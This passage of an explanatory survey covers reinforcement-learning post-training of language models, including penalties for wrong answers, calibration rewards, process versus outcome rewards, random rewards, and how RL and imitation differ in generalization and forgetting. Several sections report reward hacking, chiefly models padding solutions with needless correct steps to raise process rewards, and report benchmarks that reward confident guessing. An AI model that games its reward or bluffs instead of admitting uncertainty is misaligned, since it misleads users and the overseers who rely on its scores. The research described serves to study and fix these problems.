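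Across seven tests of conversation, writing and following instructions, a 14-billion-parameter model trained in this way scored 3.29 points higher on average than one trained only with a reward model. An 8-billion-parameter model gained 2.6 points. Practice at choosing between two answers seems to have improved the models' own writing, even though a random guess is right half the time. This is better evidence of a general change than a higher score on more two-option questions would be. It also resembles Hildenbrand and Wiley's finding that multiple-choice practice helped students write better explanations.

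However, when Zhang and colleagues trained the model only on this closed format, its responses became very short. To prevent this, they added a small amount of ordinary training with a reward model. They also left out questions the model already got right more than 85% of the time, which probably removed many of the weakest wrong options.

### When a wrong answer costs nothing

Right-or-wrong scoring can encourage guessing on open questions too, where the alternative is to say "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, an answer with a 5% chance of being right is worth 0.05 points on average, while admitting ignorance is worth nothing. A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If the chance of being right is $p$ and a wrong answer costs $c$ points, the average score for answering is

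$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

Setting the penalty to $c = t/(1-t)$ makes the expected score from answering positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a penalty of 1 point, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. The penalty is 3 points for a threshold of 75% and 9 points for 90%. With a penalty of a third of a point, a random guess among four options scores zero on average.

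In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this reasoning to explain why models confidently state falsehoods. They compare models to students who guess on multiple-choice exams and bluff on written ones. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues trace the errors themselves to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. A birthday is an arbitrary fact, so no general pattern separates the right date from the wrong ones. The researchers prove a lower limit on such errors for models whose probabilities match the training text well. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

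A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but right-or-wrong tests give no credit for that. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first answers "I don't know" to the remaining 30 and scores 70. The second guesses on those 30, gets 3 right and scores 73, although it has made 27 false statements. With a penalty of 1 point for each error, the second model would score only 46.

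Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong marking with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave at most partial credit for it. The researchers propose adding penalties for wrong answers to such tests and stating the required confidence in the instructions. Some human exams have used such penalties, including India's JEE, an engineering entrance exam, and earlier versions of the American SAT.

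*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, calls tests with stated penalties "open rubric" evaluations. Such a test could show whether a model declines to answer more often when the instructions set a larger penalty for errors, which would test how perceived demands affect models.

The incentive argument is right about how guessing affects scores, but it is less clear how much benchmarks have caused models to guess. A benchmark doesn't change a model by itself. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, partly acknowledges this when it says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Developers would have to use the benchmark to choose between models or training methods, or use similar scoring as a reward. The 2025 paper doesn't measure how strong either influence is.

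GPT-4 is one suggestive example. Before reinforcement learning, it was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. Afterwards, it was less well calibrated. But its training changed in other ways too, so this doesn't show that right-or-wrong scoring was the cause.

### Rewarding honest confidence

An experiment that changes only the reward gives better evidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give both an answer and its confidence in that answer, from 0 to 1. The reward starts with the usual 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. It then subtracts the squared gap between that number and the stated confidence, a measure known as the Brier score:

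$$R = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2$$

If the true chance of being right is $p$ and the stated confidence is $q$, the average reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. For a given $p$, the reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right, and that maximum rises as its answers improve. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.09 when the model states 30% confidence, but −0.40 when it states 100%.

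Some measures of calibration can reward deliberately wrong answers. If the reward were the Brier score alone, a model could earn the highest possible reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues show that a logarithmic penalty can cause a similar problem even when training also rewards right answers. With that penalty, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn zero.

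The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with several paragraphs of text. To make some questions uncertain, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They tested the model on HotpotQA and six other question sets. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
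|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward reduced calibration error on HotpotQA, because accuracy rose, but increased it on the other tests. The trained model was right 63% of the time on HotpotQA and 53.9% on the other tests, so its calibration errors of 0.37 and 0.46 are what it would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The reward did not depend on confidence, so training did not encourage the model to report it accurately.

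Including confidence in the reward changed the model's behaviour in a way that accuracy alone would not have shown. Damani and colleagues also tested whether the model needed only a reminder to think about its uncertainty. When they gave the same instructions to the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, its calibration error fell only slightly, to 0.34 on HotpotQA and 0.39 elsewhere. The model trained with the confidence reward kept most of its advantage even without reflecting on its uncertainty, with errors of 0.09 and 0.26, so the reward accounts for most of the difference.

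This method teaches a model to state its confidence in its guesses, but not to stop guessing. The average reward for an honest guess is $p^2$, which is never below zero, so "I don't know" still can't earn more. A developer could program a system to withhold answers below some level of confidence. But on new tasks, the stated confidence was wrong by 21 percentage points on average, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

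Learning to decline questions is a separate problem. Damani and colleagues cite *AbstentionBench*, a 2025 study that found that training models to reason often made them worse at declining when they should. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also combines a right-or-wrong reward with the Brier score, but it uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning as well. Like the earlier method, it aims to make confidence more accurate, and its reward for answers gives no credit for declining.

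### Does the reward need a right answer?

A reward model can also judge a whole response without an answer key. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared this with right-or-wrong checking in *Where and What to Reward*. They trained Qwen3-4B on sets of 5,000 prompts, which were mathematics problems, questions from many subjects or ordinary chat requests. The reward came from either a verifier that checked the final answer or a reward model trained on human preferences, and almost everything else stayed the same.

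| Prompts and reward | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

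The choice of prompts and reward made little difference to mathematics scores. A model trained only on chat requests, with no answer key, did almost as well on MATH500 as one trained on mathematics with a verifier. The verifier helped more on AIME, a set of competition problems, where the model trained with it scored 14.3% and the chat-trained model scored 11.7%. Most of the gain therefore doesn't require right-or-wrong rewards, probably because the model already had much of this ability before this training and several kinds of training can bring it out. Training on about 1,000 chat requests raised the MATH500 score to 76.4%.

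Yin and colleagues say that the models improved at reasoning, citing a fall in "reasoning errors" on MATH500 from 26.6% to between 19.6% and 21.6%. But this category includes every incorrect answer, whatever the cause, and excludes only correct answers that were badly formatted. The fall therefore can't be mainly due to better formatting, but it doesn't show that the reasoning behind the right answers was sound. Guo and colleagues checked that by counting lucky rewards. The gains in code after training on mathematics are better evidence of a general change, although the training could also have brought out existing ability.

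Conversation scores depended much more on the training. Among models trained with a reward model, scores rose as the training prompts became more like ordinary chat, while both verifier-trained models scored 35% or below. The chat-trained model wrote longer responses, but it still led on Arena-Hard, another conversation test, when the scoring discounted length and formatting. It scored 77.0%, compared with 62.8% for the model trained on mathematics with a verifier.

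Another language model judged the conversations, so its preferences could account for part of the difference. When Yin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge instead, the chat-trained model still beat the model trained on mathematics with a verifier, but its lead on AlpacaEval 2 shrank from 31 points to 13.

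## Does rewarding only the final answer teach the underlying task?

A program that checks only final answers can reward bad working even when a model has no options to guess from. Suppose that a model makes two attempts at 7 × 8 − 6 × 4, which equals 32:

| Attempt | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Outcome reward | Process rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 × 8 = 54 | 6 × 4 = 22 | 54 − 22 = 32 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
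| B | 7 × 8 = 56 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 56 − 24 = 30 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

Attempt A contains two errors that cancel out, so its final answer is right. Attempt B has both products right but the subtraction wrong. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so A gets full marks and B gets none. A process reward grades every step, so A gets credit only for the subtraction and B gets credit for both products.

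In the notation of Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, slightly simplified, the two kinds of training try to maximize

$$J_{\text{outcome}}=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big], \qquad J_{\text{process}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k(x,y_{\le k})\Big]$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ is the whole response, $K$ is the number of steps and $R_k$ is the grade for step $k$, given everything written up to that point.

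An outcome reward doesn't identify which parts of a response deserve credit. GRPO, a common RL method that compares each attempt with the average for its group, applies the same score to every word in a response, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. If A and B were the only attempts, training with the outcome reward would make the wrong products more likely and the right ones less likely, while training with the process reward would do the opposite.

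Over many attempts, outcome rewards do better than this example suggests. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, show that GRPO makes a step more likely if it appears in a larger share of successful attempts than of failed ones. If four of eight attempts succeed, and "7 × 8 = 54" appears in one of the four successes and three of the four failures, training makes that error less likely.

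Rewarding only the final answer can leave an error uncorrected if the error regularly cancels out. A model that made every product 2 too small would still get every question that subtracts one product from another right, such as 7 × 8 − 6 × 4. Only a different kind of question, such as 7 × 8 + 6 × 4, would expose the mistake.

### Steering a hidden machine

It is hard to tell whether a language model has learned a task or only a way to score well on it, because nobody knows exactly what its internal activity should look like. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) avoids this problem by using simple tasks. Each task is a hidden automaton, a machine with a few states that can move to another state whenever it receives a symbol. The agent is a small network that sees every symbol but never the state. It chooses the symbol on about half of the steps, and the environment picks one at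 random on the rest. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the machine finishes in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent succeeds if the number of 1s is even at the end. If it controls the last step and knows the state, it can always succeed. If the last symbol is random, its chance is 50% whatever happened before. The two cases are equally likely, so the best possible success rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. Allchin divides the agent's success rate by this figure, so perfect play scores 1 and random play scores 0.67.

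Allchin separately measures whether the network keeps track of the state by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the true state from the network's internal activity. The probe gap is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always naming the most common state. It is zero if the probe extracts no useful information.

The table gives results for parity and for a second task, in which the symbols form a binary number that must be divisible by 3.

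| Training | Parity: score | Parity: probe gap | Divisible by 3: score | Divisible by 3: probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random play) | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| Weak RL | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Weak RL for five times as long | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Stronger RL | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Labels giving the true state | – | about 0.46 | – | about 0.60 |

Weak RL left both measurements at chance. The stronger method helped, but its probe gaps were still well below those of the same kind of network trained on the true states. That network predicted the state perfectly, even in sequences four times as long as those in training, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the failures.

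Allchin suggests that the final reward carries too little information about early actions. In the parity task, one random symbol makes even and odd equally likely, whatever came before it. With ten steps left, an action affects the result only if the agent controls all ten, which has a probability of about 0.1%. This calculation assumes that the agent's later choices don't depend on the symbols it sees, so it describes the start of training better than the end.

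Parity is a permutation automaton, which means no symbol moves two different states to the same state. The current state always depends on earlier symbols, so the agent has to keep a running count. A task that depends only on the last symbol is much easier, because the agent can ignore the earlier ones.

To test whether this property predicts failure, Allchin generated 153 new automata and trained five networks on each with the stronger method. Allchin counted an automaton as a probe failure if, on average, the probe achieved less than half the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state.

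| Type of automaton | Failed the probe | Passed the probe, score below 0.85 | Passed the probe, score 0.85 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation (103) | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other (50) | 20 | 13 | 17 |

A high score was good evidence here that a model had learned the underlying state. Of the 28 automata with scores of 0.85 or more, 26 also passed the probe, and the other 2 were among the 106 that failed it. A high score may be weaker evidence elsewhere, because Allchin excluded tasks that random play already solves, and a counting task leaves little room for a shortcut like the position of a star.

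Low scores were harder to interpret. In 21 of the 125 low-scoring cases, the probe could read the state, but the agent still controlled the machine poorly.

The most effective remedy changed what the agent could observe. At each step of a task about divisibility by 5, Allchin added a symbol that identified the current state 10% of the time and was random otherwise. This change alone raised the score to 0.90 and the probe gap to 0.38, compared with a gap of 0.14 when the added symbol was always random.

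Allchin also trained the network to predict the extra symbol before seeing it, which it could do better than chance only by working out the state. The score rose slightly to 0.93, and the probe gap rose to 0.47. On sequences longer than those in training, the score rose from 0.61 to 0.80. Most of the improvement under training conditions therefore came from seeing the extra symbols, while predicting them mainly helped the network generalize to longer sequences.

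Allchin also tried a reward at every step, based on the change in the best achievable chance of success. This raised the probe gap to 0.30 for parity and 0.35 for divisibility by 3. However, calculating this reward requires knowing the true state, and with a language model, a person or an automated grader has to judge the steps.

### Grading the steps

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared supervising only final answers with supervising each reasoning step on school math word problems. The two methods produced about the same number of right answers, and supervising only final answers required less labelling. But getting the reasoning right required feedback on the steps, or a learned reward model that imitated such feedback. In their best system, 3.4% of right answers had faulty reasoning, down from 14.0% in the best earlier system.

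In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder mathematics problems. They collected 800,000 human labels for individual solution steps, then trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers. They used each reward model to select the best of 1,860 solutions to every problem. The selected solution had the right answer for 78.2% of problems with the model trained on steps and 72.4% with the model trained on final answers. The reward models were used only to select from finished solutions, so the model that wrote the solutions could not adapt to either reward model.

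Outcome rewards have since become the usual choice for training on mathematics and code. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had tried step rewards for its reasoning model R1 and abandoned them. It found steps hard to define and judge, and thought using a trained model to judge them would lead to reward hacking, in which the model being trained scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

Researchers still use process rewards where the final answer gives too little guidance. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) used one for a competition problem that some of their models almost never solved. Another language model gave partial credit for each of five key parts of the solution.

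Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so developers also estimate each step's value from outcomes. In a simple version, they have the model complete a partial solution many times and grade the latest step by how often the final answer is right. Pan and colleagues report that estimates of this kind began in mathematics and have spread to systems that look up documents.

Errors that cancel out can mislead this method. Suppose a model is calculating 7 × 8 − 6 × 4, which equals 32. If it writes "7 × 8 = 54" and makes no further mistakes, it gets 30 and fails. If it then also writes "6 × 4 = 22", it gets 32 and succeeds, so the method would reward the second error.

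### Padding a solution with easy steps

A reward model that is good at choosing between solutions can still fail when used to train another model. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that some learned rewards for individual steps produced worse models than rewards based only on whether the final answer was right. Models could earn high rewards by repeating correct but unnecessary steps.

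Padding a solution with correct steps can raise its process reward because the formula adds up $K$ grades, and $K$ depends on how many steps the model writes. Attempt B earns 2 points. If it also included "8 × 7 = 56" and "4 × 6 = 24", it would earn 4 points, more than the 3 for a complete and correct solution, although its answer would still be wrong. Averaging the grades removes the advantage of length, but padding can still make an error matter less. One wrong step in three gives an average of 67%, while one in ten gives 90%.

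The 2024 paper's remedy is to cap the total reward for a solution, however many steps it has. Allchin's step reward has a similar safeguard, since it gives nothing extra for a step that leaves the chance of success unchanged. Neither method helps if the judge mistakes a wrong step for a right one, because training will then reinforce steps that only look convincing.

Marton's students similarly read just closely enough to answer the questions inserted in their text. But the students adapted to questions they could predict, while a model first produces padding by chance and training then reinforces it. To stop the padding, developers have to change the reward so that it no longer raises the score.

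### New abilities or better selection?

Even when outcome rewards raise a model's score with sound reasoning, the model may only be using methods it already had more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

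$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An invented example with two problems shows how training can raise the average score while reducing the number of problems a model can solve at all.

| Model | Problem 1, per attempt | Problem 2, per attempt | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems. Models trained with RLVR solved more problems than their base models (the same models before this training) when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. During another training run, accuracy with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the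 share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

More attempts also give a model more chances to get the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind right answers to some of the hardest problems. In one set of school problems, the base model got the right answer to 25 of these and gave at least one valid solution for 24. The trained model also got 25 right, with valid reasoning for 23. The programming results support the same conclusion, since a program is unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

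Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) selects reasoning that the base model can already produce. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, extended the range of problems the learning model could solve.

A model that solves fewer problems after training, given 256 attempts at each, may still have gained new abilities, because losses on some problems can hide gains on others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked only the problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts, and found that some became solvable during training. When updates came only from the hardest problems, those with no successes in eight attempts, the trained model solved more problems within 256 attempts than the base model did. Training on easier problems could lower that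 number. The decline may therefore come partly from continuing to train on problems that the model already solves.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also checked the working, using a puzzle in which a program can judge every step. A small model first learned simple rewriting rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". It then had to reduce longer strings to a single letter, and was rewarded only for the format and the final letter. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more space than the model had.

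Before RL, the model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards it could reliably solve hard problems within 16 attempts, mostly by using valid combined steps such as turning "bae" directly into "a". It had never seen a combined step in its earlier training, and the reward gave no credit for using one.

The outcome reward could also have led the model to invent false rules that happened to produce the right letter. When the researchers trained the model to imitate its own successful attempts, it used many invalid steps, because this method copies everything in those attempts. The model used far fewer after RL, which fits the earlier point about steps that are more common in failures.

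The approach also worked for Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on a task that involved simplifying logic circuits. The model learned combined steps that transferred to a pattern its training had never required.

This is strong evidence that rewarding only the final answer can teach valid procedures that the base model almost never completes. But the model built these procedures from rules it already knew, and its earlier training affected which ones it could build. These findings are therefore compatible with Yue and colleagues' if "new" means a new combination of existing skills.

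The model also has to succeed occasionally, or an outcome reward has nothing to strengthen. Clay and colleagues rewarded models only for producing a particular film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, while one that produced it about 0.5% of the time never learned. With eight attempts per update, for instance, the chance of at least one success would be about 25% for the first model and 4% for the second.

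More detailed rewards can reportedly teach behaviour the base model almost never produces. For the quotation, the reward measured how many letters the model would have to change to match it. This gives the model a lot of information about the answer, so the result shows that RL can pass on what the designer knows, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model can discover a method alone.

Researchers have also looked for new abilities inside models. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that training mostly strengthened existing internal features, but 13 new features linked to reasoning also emerged. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) looked at how models represent arithmetic errors internally and concluded that RLVR changed the models' outputs without reshaping those representations. The two studies examined different things,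 so both may be right.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that longer reinforcement learning extended what models could solve on some difficult tasks, but its gains leveled off on others. It says conflicting results often reflect how well the base model already suits the task.

### When random rewards raise scores

Depending on the base model, training can improve accuracy even when rewards are unrelated to whether answers are correct. Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 mathematics test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama3 and OLMo2.

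Shao and colleagues traced the gain to clipping, GRPO's limit on how much each update can change a word's probability. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 0.5 must stay between 0.4 and 0.6. For a word with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has any effect. Random increases and decreases therefore don't quite cancel out, and words that the model already favours become more likely. Qwen already tended to solve problems by writing computer code without running it, and the share of responses that did this rose from 65% to over 90%.

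In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that the answers Qwen already favoured were often memorized. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It reproduced none of the problems from a test published after its release. Part of the gain from training also came from learning the expected format, since even before training, the model scored much better when the researchers left out the usual chat formatting.

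The next test used newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Correct rewards, which depended on how close the answer was, improved Qwen steadily until it surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) offers a similar explanation, in which such rewards activate the recall of stored answers.

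Memorization doesn't explain all the gains from random rewards, since Chen and colleagues also found them in Llama and QwQ models. They calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to provide a useful signal. They suggest that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it produces few wrong answers for them to reinforce.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested this by giving two versions of OLMo-2 the same two sets of responses and random rewards. One version came from the end of pretraining, and the other from early in the next stage, which uses more carefully selected data. The later version gained more on average with both sets of responses (4.5 points against 0.6, and 13.7 against 2.9). Since both versions had learned from the same wrong answers, the difference must have come from the models.

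Mao and colleagues also trained versions of OLMo-2 from different stages of pretraining on newly generated arithmetic problems. Neither correct nor random rewards helped the versions from early in pretraining. With training that started from the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from a starting level of 2.5%, while random rewards raised it by only 4.3 points.

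For a version of the model from early in the next stage, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, but four of the eight runs accounted for most of the gain. Across twelve versions from that stage, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. Random rewards are therefore an unreliable way to train a model, although they can sometimes bring out abilities it already has.

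The prompt can help bring out skills the model already has. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random text but kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, one training run raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The random text contained no arithmetic, so the model can't have learned arithmetic from it. Mao and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to combine skills it already had, or to produce more reliably the correct responses it could already give.

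Clay and colleagues report that random rewards can improve performance when training covers a narrow subject in which the model is already likely to answer correctly, but that they harm performance when the prompts cover many subjects.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the cause of the gains an open question, because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping. It also notes that Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

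Comparing correct rewards with random ones can show how much a model learns from knowing which answers are right. Correct rewards raised Qwen's score on MATH-500 by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. For OLMo-2 at the end of pretraining, the difference was 75.2 points on new arithmetic problems.

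## Does reinforcement learning generalize better than imitation?

A developer who already has worked solutions can train a model to copy them through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses no reward. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of imitation with RL in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* and concluded that SFT leads models to memorize, while RL helps them generalize.

In the card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model followed written directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast", and the test used terms such as "left" and "slightly right". The prompt always stated the current rule. Other tests kept the rules and changed the pictures, from black suits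 to red ones or from New York to other cities.

Chu and colleagues gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama model some initial supervised fine-tuning, then continued with either reinforcement learning or more supervised fine-tuning, using the same amount of computation for each.

| Change in the test | Starting model | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
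| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text, new directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images, new directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

(For navigation with new directions, the figures are the share of individual steps that were right.)

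RL improved every result and SFT made every result worse. But when the rules changed, most of the gap between them came from SFT's losses. In text navigation, SFT scored 79.5 points below the starting model, which could already handle "left" and "right", while RL scored 11 points above it. RL's gains were much larger when only the pictures changed.

RL also gave the model extra practice at revising its answers, because a checking program commented on each attempt. RL raised the card-game score under the new rule by 5.99 points with up to ten checks, but by 0.48 points with one check, so practice at revising seems to explain much of the gain on that task.

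*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) closely reproduced the RL results of an earlier study of robot-control models. In that study, RL-trained models succeeded in about 75% of unfamiliar situations and SFT-trained models in about 55%. The RL-trained models also did better in familiar situations, by 94% to 78%, so most of their advantage may come from being better at the task overall.

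### Why training on a model's own attempts could help

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 50% of its attempts and by method B in 10%, and fails in the other 40%. RL rewards A and B equally. In an idealized case, it removes the failures and keeps the ratio between the two methods, so the model ends up using A 83% of the time and B 17%. If the model instead imitates a teacher who always uses B, it ends up using B every time.

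Both trained models always solve the problem, but the second has moved much further from where it started. Researchers usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of using method $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the trained model's. The distance is $\log(1/0.6)=0.51$ after RL and $\log(1/0.1)=2.30$ after imitation. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that removing the failures and rescaling the rest gives the smallest possible distance for a model that is always right. It also proves that, under certain conditions, a basic form of RL converges to the closest such model, even when the reward doesn't penalize distance.

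Suppose the same preferences carry over to a new problem. If only method A can solve it, the RL-trained model succeeds 83% of the time and the imitator never does. If only method B can, the RL-trained model succeeds 17% of the time and the imitator always does. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, derive this contrast more generally in a simplified model, showing that RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems, while SFT strengthens only the ones demonstrated. Whether RL or SFT generalizes better depends on which strategies the new task needs.

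RL also narrows the range of methods a model uses. Cheng and colleagues compared a Qwen model before and after RL on 240 questions, and the average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the responses after RL used a method absent from 16 pre-RL attempts at the same question, although 16 attempts can easily miss a rare method.

The results also depend on the base model. After RL on the same mathematics problems, scores on many tasks outside mathematics rose for one of the Qwen and Gemma models and fell for the other. SFT harmed Gemma's performance on all such tasks, but the Qwen model trained with SFT beat the RL-trained ones on a difficult science test. The solutions used for SFT came from a larger Qwen model, which probably made them easier for another Qwen model to learn from.

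### Learning something new and keeping old abilities

Staying close to the starting model mainly explains why RL preserves old abilities. Whether a newly learned skill works in new conditions is a separate question. Shenfeld and colleagues trained language models on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested them on unrelated tasks. When RL and SFT did equally well on the new task, the RL models had lost less ability on the unrelated ones. The KL distance, with the two models swapped in the formula, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image network.

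The image network had to label each handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so "8" was a correct label for a 4. With the same SFT loss, how much the network forgot depended on which correct labels it was trained on. It forgot more than under RL when the labels were chosen arbitrarily, and less when they were the ones closest to its existing predictions. Training it to imitate the outputs of an RL-trained network led to about as much forgetting as RL.

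*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) measured both sides of the trade-off in larger models. These are its results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points. The SFT answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Trained task | Gain on that task: SFT | Gain: RL | Average loss on other tasks: SFT | Loss: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 18.4 | 27.8 | 3.4 |
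| General knowledge | 11.1 | 14.6 | 38.5 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 60.4 | 36.4 | −0.5 |

RL consistently did less harm to the model's old abilities than SFT, though it did not always teach the new task better. Removing the explicit penalty on KL distance usually made little difference. SFT on correct answers from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, while SFT on new answers that the model generated at the start of each pass through the data caused little or none. The examples apparently have to be updated as the model changes to protect its old abilities.

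KL distance can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues found that it did not always track forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), an RL-trained model kept more of its old ability than an SFT-trained one, even though the RL-trained model's outputs had moved further. SFT had reorganized more of the internal circuits that the old task relied on. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) similarly found that SFT quickly added specialized internal features, while RL changed existing ones gradually.

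Developers can also protect old abilities by mixing old examples into the training data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simple mathematical model with one old behaviour and one new one. In this model, SFT on new examples alone eliminates the old behaviour. If 20% of the examples are old, the old behaviour keeps a 20% share.

### Varying the instructions

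In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced SFT's failure on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right", then tested them with prompts that used other labels, such as 1 for up. A Llama model that solved 92% of the puzzles with the original labels solved none with the new ones.

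The researchers then gave the model the same new prompts but scored its answers by the old labels, and 90% were correct. The model had learned to solve the puzzle but was ignoring the instructions, which had been identical in every training example, so it could reduce the training loss without reading them. Models had mostly followed the new instructions early in training, so this failure, too, was largely the loss of an ability they already had.

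Lin and colleagues tried two changes to the data. The first varied the instructions. Each Sokoban example used four random words for the directions and defined them, and the card examples used several values for the face cards. The second added written reasoning before each answer. The table shows success rates for their Qwen model.

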